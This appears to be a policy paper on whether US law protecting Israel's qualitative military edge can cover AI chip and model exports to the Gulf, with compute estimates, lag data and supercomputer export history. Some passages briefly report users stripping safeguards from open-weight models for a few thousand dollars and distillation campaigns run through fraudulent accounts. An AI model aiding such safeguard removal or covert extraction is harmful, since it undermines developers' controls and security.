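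The law works better when AI comes inside a weapon, because officials then have to assess the weapon anyway, but they can still miss later improvements. If a weapon becomes more capable after certification, the President must report this to Congress at least 45 days before delivery. But a new certification, with a new QME determination, is required only if the upgrade to major defense equipment costs $14 million or more. That threshold is reasonable for a new radar, but a better AI model might cost much less to install, and the first Saudi F-35 may be five years from delivery.

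### Bills that come close

No bill that Congress took up in 2026 appears to require a QME determination for chips or models. Of these bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act copies the most from arms-sale law. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Commerce would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licensed chips such as Nvidia's H200 for a "country of concern", and Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the export. The bill would forbid such licenses for more powerful chips, including the best of the Blackwell family, to which the GB300 belongs.

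The countries of concern are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, plus any others under an American arms embargo that the Secretary of State adds. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not on the list. For countries not on the list, the bill would make exports easier by exempting qualifying American cloud companies from some licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. By July, the senators leading work on the annual defense bill planned to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026).

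Other measures concern Israel, but they aim to help it rather than to review sales to its neighbors. Section 224 of the House defense bill would link American and Israeli work on defense technology, including AI and autonomous systems, The Intercept (2026) reported. A bill from the Office of Rep. Jackson (2026) cites Israel's edge as a reason for joint research on new technologies. A December 2025 law, printed in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to continually assess how foreign arms embargoes affect Israel's ability to maintain its edge. Congress has not asked for a similar assessment of US chip sales to the Gulf.

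Congress could close the gap by reclassifying certain chips or model weights as defense articles. The existing QME requirement would then apply automatically to large sales of them, though lawmakers would still have to decide which chips and weights to include. Khawam notes that Congress reclassified commercial satellites this way in the defense act for fiscal year 1999, moving control over them from Commerce to State, because lawmakers were worried about technology reaching China.

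### Design, user or use

A government can draw the line by what an item is, by who gets it or by what they do with it.

The State Department uses an item's design to decide whether it counts as military. The Commerce Department's chip controls also start from design, relying on measures such as processing power. An official can check these on a data sheet before anything ships. But manufacturers can check them too, and Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the thresholds then in force. Processing power, a measure of how much a chip can do, also doesn't indicate how its owner will use it.

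Commerce also applies tests based on who uses the chips. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever the company operates. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires applicants for certain chip exports to list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Iran, Russia or five other places. Remote users matter because the people who run programs in a data center often don't own it. Tests based on the user work badly where a state and its companies are hard to separate. In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Zalayat (2026) points out that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, oversees both the country's AI research and its security services. In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain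 answers directly to the crown prince.

A test based on use comes closest to what Israel cares about, but nobody can observe future use at the time of sale. For H200 exports to China, Commerce makes exporters certify that their customers screen out the Chinese military. Two analysts whom Khawam cites found that this poses "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect the chips once they arrive. A supplier that sells a service has more control, but it can also use that control against the edge holder. In September 2025 Microsoft suspended some of the cloud and AI services it had provided to the Israeli military because of how they were used.

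Three examples show how the tests diverge.

| Example | By design | By user | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data center that serves hospitals by day and military targeting by night | Civilian | Military, if the armed forces are a customer | Military at night |
| A coding model that also finds software flaws | Disputable | Depends on who has access | Depends on whether the user repairs the flaws or exploits them |
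| A logistics model | Civilian | Military, if the armed forces run it | Military when it plans ammunition deliveries |

Israel's edge depends on how much compute a government could take over in a crisis. If the armed forces have a whole data center for eight hours a night, they get a third of its computing. Counting only that third would understate what they could use in a war, when the government could take the rest from the hospitals. Amir Eshel, the former Israeli air force commander, would judge a neighbor's fighters in the same way. Ownership makes some difference, because an American company running the center might refuse or shut the service down from abroad, while a national company under the crown prince could not.

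The coding model is the hardest of the three to classify. If a purpose-built hacking tool is on the Munitions List, a general model that hacks equally well arguably provides "equivalent performance capabilities" and could be a defense article. The same reasoning would cover many of the tools programmers use every day. Officials can't separate the ability to fix flaws from the ability to exploit them, because a model finds a flaw in the same way whatever its user intends. A supplier can at least add filters to a closed model, but not to one with open weights.

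A logistics model could strengthen an air force, though few people would call it a weapon. Suppose one improved the planning of spare parts enough to raise the share of a 300-aircraft fleet that is ready to fly from 60% to 70%. The air force would have 30 more aircraft available each day, which is well over half the number of F-35s in the Saudi sale, though these aircraft would be less capable. The software would not have needed a QME determination. The QME definition does not mention logistics, but its list of military means is not exhaustive.

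Commerce's rules on thermal cameras suggest a workable way to combine performance limits with checks on the buyer. Cameras that record more than 60 frames a second need a license for almost every destination. For some slower, consumer-ready cameras, Commerce can let exporters sell freely to civilian users in a group of mostly allied countries. Armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies do not count as civilian. For AI, officials could similarly use performance to decide which sales to review, and then ask what the buyer's government could do with the item. Conditions on use would be worth writing into the contract, but the assessment should not depend on them. The drawback is that many ordinary commercial sales would go through a military review.

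No version of the line would cover military AI that a country builds without an American sale. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post describes Egyptian engineers testing image recognition and route planning on the Hamza-2 drone, with Chinese help in fitting models onto small processors. The writer, a fellow at the Middle East Forum, concludes that Israel can no longer judge threats mainly by counting platforms, and that what matters is whether Egypt can retrain its own models. The article gives little evidence of how well these systems work, but if its description is right, American export law cannot control part of the change in the regional balance.

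### Is a cyberattack a "conventional" threat?

Whether a coding model's skill at attacking networks affects Israel's QME depends on the meaning of "conventional", which Congress did not define. The QME definition does not mention cyber operations, either as a threat or as one of Israel's superior means.

"Conventional" could exclude only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in which case a cyberattack by a hostile army would count as conventional. The word could also refer more narrowly to soldiers, ships and aircraft. The phrase "damages and casualties" somewhat supports the narrower reading, since it fits a battle better than the theft of data.

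Other parts of the definition favor the broader reading. The definition covers non-state actors, who seldom fight like regular armies. It also counts Israel's command, communication and surveillance systems as part of the edge, and these are likely targets for a cyberattack. If an enemy used malicious code to disable Israel's radars before an air raid, an official assessing the raid could hardly leave out the cyberattack.

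A sensible middle position would count a cyber operation if it supported an armed attack or did the kind of damage that an armed attack does, such as shutting down a power grid. Officials reviewing a sale would then have to consider how well a model can break into networks, which the narrow reading would let them ignore. Ordinary espionage and propaganda would stay outside the definition, which would omit part of what worries Israelis. Zalayat considers Qatar the immediate threat, because AI of its own would let it run much more sophisticated influence campaigns against Israel. Such campaigns could do serious harm, but they are not a conventional military threat on any natural reading.

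### The 35,000 chips as a trial case

The Commerce Department approved the chip exports to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). If the law had required officials to treat each order as major defense equipment, they would first have needed to know how much compute each buyer was getting.

A GB300 processor can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. If 35,000 of them ran for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of capacity, the total would be:

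35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is enough to train a large general-purpose model. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two such processors, so if Commerce was counting modules, the number of processors doubles. Estimates of the electricity needed differ. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 chips with one 100-megawatt data center. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute uses a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each, which gives 70 megawatts.

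The buyer could also run existing models instead of training new ones. At its reported peak during the war with Iran, the Pentagon used about 20 billion tokens in a day, or 231,000 a second. Handling that would take about 231 chips, less than 0.7% of the order, if each processed 1,000 tokens a second, or about 2,300 chips, 7% of the order, if each processed 100. Both speeds are assumptions, and the true one depends on the model. Even at the slower speed, a rule that reserved 90% of the chips for civilians would leave the buyer's armed forces with more capacity than the Pentagon used that day.

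Officials would then cover the four matters that the law requires for major defense equipment. The last, any further security assurances to Israel, would be the easiest because officials would only have to look up what the US government had promised. The Commerce Department did not mention Israel in its announcement.

They could also say what new capacity Israel might need, since Israelis have already described it. Zalayat recommends a long-term national AI strategy, heavy investment in skilled people, and measures to keep them from leaving. A government committee had warned in August 2025 that states that were slow to organize would "fall behind irreversibly". The United States could sell Israel chips as compensation, but it cannot supply a national strategy or a generation of researchers as it supplies refueling aircraft.

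Officials can only partly assess the effect on the regional balance. They can count chips, and by that measure Israel is at a disadvantage. Zalayat writes that the Gulf states are getting chips and computing infrastructure on a scale "unmatched in Israel", and expects them to develop military and intelligence capabilities that only Israel has had in the region. Israel has the advantage in locally trained specialists, which matters because foreign experts may leave when a war starts. According to a workforce report that Just Security cites, over 90% of Israel's AI specialists were educated in Israel, while only around 15% of the UAE's were educated in the UAE. Officials can't tell from either measure how a battle would go, but the law requires an evaluation of the tactical balance as well as the strategic one.

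Officials would be stuck on the remaining matter, Israel's capacity to deal with the buyer's improved capabilities. An F-35 arrives with a known range and known sensors, but chips have no military capability until someone runs a model on them. Officials could choose a scenario, such as Saudi Arabia using a tenth of its chips and the best open-weight model to search satellite pictures for Israeli air defenses, and ask Israeli commanders whether they could cope. The answer would be useful, but it would apply to a capability the officials had assumed.

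A data center is a large building that cannot move. Iranian missiles and drones hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, and Amazon's servers there were offline from early March until at least July. In a war, Israel could presumably strike a buyer's data centers too, but it could not recover models that the buyer had already copied onto drones and vehicles.

On this evidence, an official could reasonably have found that 35,000 chips for each company would not harm Israel's edge in the next few years. No publicly known military program depended on them, the buyers were short of experts, and the chips would be in places that were easy to hit. Such a finding would be harder to defend for the sales likely to follow. Soliman calls the order modest but says it establishes the legal mechanism for "a massive compute buildup in both countries". Humain has spoken of 600,000 chips over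 three years. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt data center campus called Stargate, which at Soliman's ratio means 2.5 million chips, about 70 times G42's order. American companies are to use much of it, so the Emirati government would not control all that compute in peacetime. Assessing only the first 35,000 chips would miss this gradual growth, which the law's continuous assessment was meant to address.

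### The case for selling, and the conditions

American supporters of the sales are thinking mainly about China. Soliman argues that the US and China are in a "compute marathon" in which total computing power decides who leads, and that the US has to build abroad to stay ahead. The Gulf states have money, land and spare electricity, and if they build data centers with American chips, those centers add to the American total. Chinese companies can supply the chips instead if Washington refuses to sell them.

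Supporters also expect the sales to make the buyers more dependent on Washington, and there is some evidence for this. According to Zalayat, the US discovered in 2022 that technology G42 had passed to the Chinese company Huawei had helped China improve missiles that threaten American aircraft. Under American pressure, the UAE agreed to cut G42's ties with Huawei to keep its access to advanced American systems. But buyers of chips depend on their supplier less than buyers of fighter jets do, because chips need no regular supply of spare parts, and those already running will keep running if the supplier cuts off further sales.

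The November approvals came with security and reporting requirements that Commerce has not published, though Soliman has urged it to. Zalayat reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had to keep the new chips physically separate from any system that uses Huawei's technology. This helps Israel somewhat, since a leak to China could eventually help Iran. But the requirements are meant to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips or computing time to someone the US has not approved. If G42 complied fully, all 35,000 chips would stay in the UAE under Emirati control, and a QME assessment would have to start from that situation.

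### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into its most favored group of countries, but buyers there still need a license for advanced chips unless they are on an approved list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press reports that described the chips as license-free for the whole country. The list includes G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes every agency of the Emirati government, and the rule specifically names the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise, and by then they are supposed to have become American companies.

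Governments normally restrict who can receive sensitive goods in order to keep them from armed forces. This rule exempts the UAE's armed forces, while most private Emirati companies still need a license. Because the UAE's military no longer has to apply for one, Commerce officials can no longer use a license application to ask whether its chips would alter the region's military balance. The rule also loosens controls based on use, lifting most of the special restrictions the UAE had faced on items meant for missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more.

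Just Security describes the UAE government and G42 as having "near-unfettered" access to American AI technology. It adds that the earlier limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers were license conditions and ended with the licenses. "Near-unfettered" is roughly right for the chips, as long as G42's approval lasts. But the Commerce Department has kept its general restrictions on dangerous uses and users, and it has an export control officer in the UAE.

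An approved list can be reasonable. *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley 2024) recommended one for companies that meet strict standards, together with a review by all the relevant departments. The new rule includes a list but a more limited review. The Secretary of Commerce decides on additions within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security advisor. The rule does not mention the Pentagon, whose officials do much of the work on Israel's edge when weapons are sold.

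The department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its export controls as reasons for the change. It also said that easier access to military and other sensitive goods would "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". It did not discuss Israel's edge in its explanation. Congress had told the President by law to take steps to make Israel eligible for the license exception that the UAE's approved buyers now have for those goods. Just Security considers the rule more favorable to the UAE than to Israel and expects Israel to ask for similar treatment. Israel got the F-15, the F-16 and the F-35 before its neighbors, but the UAE seems to have received this license exception before Israel.

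## How long a lead in AI lasts

The United States let Israel buy the F-15 six years before Saudi Arabia. Washington decided how long that lead would last because nobody else could sell the aircraft. But a neighboring country can get the abilities of an American AI model without buying from the United States. Another developer may work out the same methods, train a new model on the American model's answers, or publish the weights of a model that is nearly as capable. The fourth of the five conditions is that the supplier controls supply. Whether AI meets it depends on how long others take to catch up and whether Washington can delay them.

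### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually compare closed models with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones. The results overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Nobody has published a comparison of Israel with its neighbors. But any neighbor with enough chips can run the best open-weight model, so a closed American model can't give Israel a lead much longer than the time by which open models trail closed ones.

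Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The group compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, the researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule shortens the lag, which would have been six months if they had required the open model to have the higher score outright.

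From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, according to Epoch AI, which counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest was the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

CAISI estimates the American lead at roughly eight months. It uses the item response method described earlier, gives equal weight to five fields from mathematics to hacking, and fits a trend line to each country's best models. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in hacking with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI, which tested only hacking, put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

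The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports a gap in scores instead of time, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives as 2.7%. A percentage like this depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap of eight points is only 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, yet it represents at least four months of progress. Scores can therefore be near parity even when the lag is long enough to matter to an air force.

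| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and US models, general ability | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
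| Caixin Global, on Stanford's 2026 index | Chinese and US models | 2.7% in score, no time given |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ even for a single open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The same model was six months behind on CAISI's general tests and nearly seven months behind on UK AISI's simulated networks.

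Part of the difference comes from gaps between releases. A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the model just above, count from the one just below, or fit a smooth line. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which falls between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, which is too long because Kimi scored higher, and five months counting from Gemini, which is too short because Kimi scored lower. A straight line between the two gives about seven months.

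Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open and closed models equals about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's data thus support estimates of four, six or seven months, depending on what counts as catching up.

The choice of tests affects the measured lag at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Military tasks are more like private tests because nobody outside the armed forces has practiced on them. The longer lag is therefore probably the better guide to general military work.

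The gap could also be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Even nine months would be half the 18-month lead that people in Washington used to cite. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, a House committee rejected the 18-month figure in its 2025 report on DeepSeek and put the lead closer to three months.

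### How a capability spreads

Published research is the oldest route by which AI advances spread. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls this "idea fluidity". Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main public archive in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Researchers also published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the technique of training models on human feedback. A supplier cannot withdraw a published idea. American companies could publish less in future, but that would not stop their rivals from publishing. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described the methods behind it. Other Chinese laboratories built on R1 within months.

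Open weights spread a capability faster because the recipient doesn't have to reproduce anything. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, so nobody had to license the capability to the attacker. China, as the supplier, could slow the spread, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Israel's neighbors would lose some of the benefit, but only for future models.

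Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers, and adjusts its own model's weights until those answers become its most likely responses. The method is cheap. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens. At the $4.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for output from GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, they would cost $22,500. Even at ten times that price, they would cost far less than training a leading model from scratch. The volume is more noticeable than the cost, since a heavy individual user would take 20,000 days to get through that many tokens. But a thousand accounts could collect them in 20 days while each looked like one busy programmer.

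According to the House committee, federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do something like this. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns. In testimony that April, Mahmood (2026), from the same advocacy institute, quoted an earlier House finding that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. These accusations come mostly from companies and politicians with an interest in tighter controls, but several companies made them independently.

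Distilled models may be weaker than they look. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that they could appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost", as ASIS International reports. He later accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's poor results at building exploits fit the accusation. A distilled model may do poorly at this task because American companies block many requests for exploits, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

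A supplier can do more about distillation than about published papers. It can verify customers, look for accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. CNAS (2026) considers current defenses insufficient. It describes a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April. The supplier can also cut off access altogether, but this can affect more users than intended. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licenses before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An edge holder that relied on those models would have lost access to them, as its rivals did.

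Theft of a model's weights would end the lead in that model almost at once. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over six hours. In the best-known leak, the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which was not a secret model, got out in March 2023, and outside programmers produced improved and smaller versions within weeks. Good security can prevent or delay a theft, and a thief gets only the finished model, without the methods, data and staff that would produce the next one.

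Researchers who move take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers who worked at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%, according to figures that Dotterrer cites. Over the same years, fewer researchers moved between countries. This suggests that China depends less on hiring experience from abroad. The makeup of the team behind R1 also suggests this, since nearly all of its roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China. The Gulf states still depend heavily on foreign specialists, so visa rules and employment contracts might slow them more than they would slow China.

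Finally, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, by Dotterrer's estimate. Epoch AI's data are roughly consistent with this. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Twenty-one months after GPT-4 appeared, DeepSeek released V3, which scored seven points higher on the index but was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth as many. That is a reduction of nearly threefold a year, though distillation may account for some of it.

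Developers can also improve a model they already have, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training alone. They do not need an export license to make better use of weights and chips they already have.

Events in 2026 tested how much a supplier can prolong a lead by withholding a model. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. GLM-5.3 came out four months later, and an American developer found the two comparable at building complete exploits. On that skill, withholding the model preserved a lead of about four months. The lead might have lasted longer if GPT-5.5 had not also gone on sale in April. UK AISI ranks GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps it has seen in hacking ability.

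### What falling prices do to a lead

A follower needs to be able to afford a capability as well as obtain it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the leader pays P₀ for some piece of work today, the price after t years is:

P(t) = P₀ ÷ 13^t

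Suppose the leader spends its whole budget on that work, and the follower has one tenth as much money. The follower can afford the same work once the price has fallen to a tenth, which means that 13^t = 10. So:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years

This assumes the follower gets every saving as soon as the leader does. If its models are always six months behind, it gets each saving six months late, and the total is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

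How long a lead lasts depends more on how fast prices fall than on how poor the follower is. The table gives the total in months, including the six-month lag, for Epoch AI's rate and for the threefold rate at which methods improve.

| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 9 | 14 |
| One tenth | 17 | 31 |
| One hundredth | 28 | 56 |

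Epoch AI's rate describes the cost of running already-trained models, so it applies to a country that can download a good model or buy access to one. A country that had to train its own would face a wait closer to those in the right-hand column, although cheaper chips would shorten it.

The 13-fold rate is also an average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is far faster than the average, and costs for some military tasks may fall far more slowly. The calculation also leaves out limits on how many chips the follower can buy and the time its armed forces need to put a model to use.

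It also leaves out quantity. After 1.4 years the follower can do the work once, but the leader's prices have fallen 36-fold, so even on its original budget it can do the same work 36 times. The QME law requires superior means "in sufficient quantity", and a leader could keep a large advantage in quantity after losing its advantage in quality. In hacking, though, one successful attack may be enough to do the damage.

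### The case for longer leads

Political scientists had reasons to expect much slower copying. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become harder because weapons have become much more complex. Germany quickly built battleships to rival Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but China struggled to match the F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage. A modern fighter has a huge number of interacting parts, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together exists only in the habits of experienced teams, so stolen drawings do not convey it. The imitator also needs its own laboratories, suppliers and skilled workers before it can use what it has stolen.

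The argument that complexity protects a product fails for a finished AI model, because imitators can copy the model without rebuilding it. Someone who steals the plans of an F-22 still has to build the aircraft, but someone who copies a model's weights has an identical model and can use it without understanding it, even though it may be harder to understand than any aircraft.

The argument still applies to the work done before and after a model is downloaded. Training a new leading model takes experienced engineers and very large data centers, which helps explain why every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 through 2025 was American. Fitting a model into a radar network or a command post takes knowledge of the particular equipment and unit. Although Dotterrer thinks ideas spread within weeks, he describes this "last mile" engineering as tacit and specific to each organization.

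A lead at any fixed level of ability runs out, but by then the leader may have a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. A follower whose budget grows more slowly will keep catching up with old models while falling further behind the newest. Israel has this kind of lead only as long as it gets each new model promptly, so it needs continuing access from the supplier.

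Secrecy can lengthen a lead too. Published lags start from release dates, whereas the developer may have had the model for some time:

true lead = measured lag + leader's time before release − follower's time before release

If an American laboratory used a model internally for five months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory used a comparable model internally for two, a six-month lag between the releases would mean a true lead of nine months. Epoch AI acknowledges that unreleased models may make its estimate of the lag too small. Israel would benefit militarily from an unreleased model only if the developer gave it early access and the American government allowed it.

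Secret data may be the most durable advantage. Israel's air force has recordings of Iranian air defenses that are not on the internet, and a model trained on them could do things that no general model can. Israel's neighbors could download a better general model every few months and still lack those recordings. The advantage lasts until the enemy changes its equipment or gathers similar data. It would also belong to Israel rather than the supplier, and a sale of chips to a neighbor would not remove it.

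### Months against years

These considerations suggest that a lead in specialized military systems can last a year or two, and possibly longer where secret data matter most. For general-purpose models, measured lags range from about three to ten months. American security measures and restrictions seem able to lengthen those lags by months, but no evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they can add years.

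Arms sales take years. One estimate puts the first Saudi F-35 delivery five years away, by which time Israel will have flown the aircraft for about 15 years. Two former officials recalled that consultations with Israel over a single weapon typically took several years. A general-purpose AI lead could begin and end before such consultations finished, since they last longer than even the 17 months in the worked example.

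The four-year cycle of QME reports has the same problem. If the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 56 points between reports, seven times the average gap between open and closed models. Every model in the first report would be obsolete by the second, including those that had given Israel its lead. The update after two years would help little, because a lead of six or eight months would have run out long before then.

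Officials could instead promise Israel a head start on each new American model, as the US has done with aircraft. The advantage would last about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, when a neighbor could download something comparable. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast Israel uses it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the repairs but not yet delivered them to users. Six months is ample time to deliver such repairs to a browser but may not be enough for a power grid.

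## Limits on computing power as a way to keep a lead

The fourth condition, that the supplier controls supply, fits AI chips better than AI models. Only a few companies make the best chips, and governments can count chips and stop shipments at the border, whereas nobody can recall a model once it is published. The United States spent decades trying to keep powerful computers from its rivals, and that effort was an earlier test of whether such control can maintain an edge.

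### The supercomputer controls

Until the mid-1980s, the Commerce Department had to approve nearly every computer sale to a communist country. It lifted this requirement for the first personal computers in January 1985, when factories around the world were making millions of them and no agency could track them all. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which came mainly from the United States and Japan. The two governments had agreed in 1984 to control those exports jointly. At first they used a list of about ten machines, but in 1991 they switched to a performance threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States then raised the threshold repeatedly, according to reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

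| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | For countries such as China and Russia, 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no license. Those in the second tier, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license. China and Russia were in the third tier, and countries that the US listed as terrorist states could buy almost nothing.

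### A test for where to draw the line

The 1996 thresholds drew on a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, start from three premises. Some problems of great importance to national security must require powerful computers. Some country of concern must have the skill to use the results. And the computers must have features that let governments control them. If all three hold, a workable threshold lies between two bounds:

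most powerful uncontrollable computer < threshold < least computing power the protected military use needs

The lower bound for an export threshold is the most powerful computer that rivals can get despite export controls, either because they can build it themselves or because it is sold too widely to track. A threshold below that burdens exporters without stopping rivals. The upper bound is the least computing power that the military use requires, and a threshold above it lets rivals buy machines that are good enough for that use. For example, designing the F-22 stealth fighter required less computing power than a supercomputer provides, so a limit on supercomputers could not have kept a rival from doing the same calculations.

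Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one group of military uses, in research and weapon design, that started at about 7,000. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. Subtracting the lower bound from each gives the room in which officials could place a threshold:

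| Date | Lower bound | Room below design uses (7,000) | Room below operational uses (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Early 1997 | 7,500 | None | 2,500 |
| End of 1999 | 16,000 | None | None |

On these figures, a threshold of 6,000 would have worked for about a year. The lower bound rises as the computer industry advances, while the computing that a given task needs stays the same or falls as software improves. New, more demanding tasks can again require computing above the lower bound, so Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 follow-up study, found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a use that was vital, within a rival's reach and impossible on widely available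 computers.

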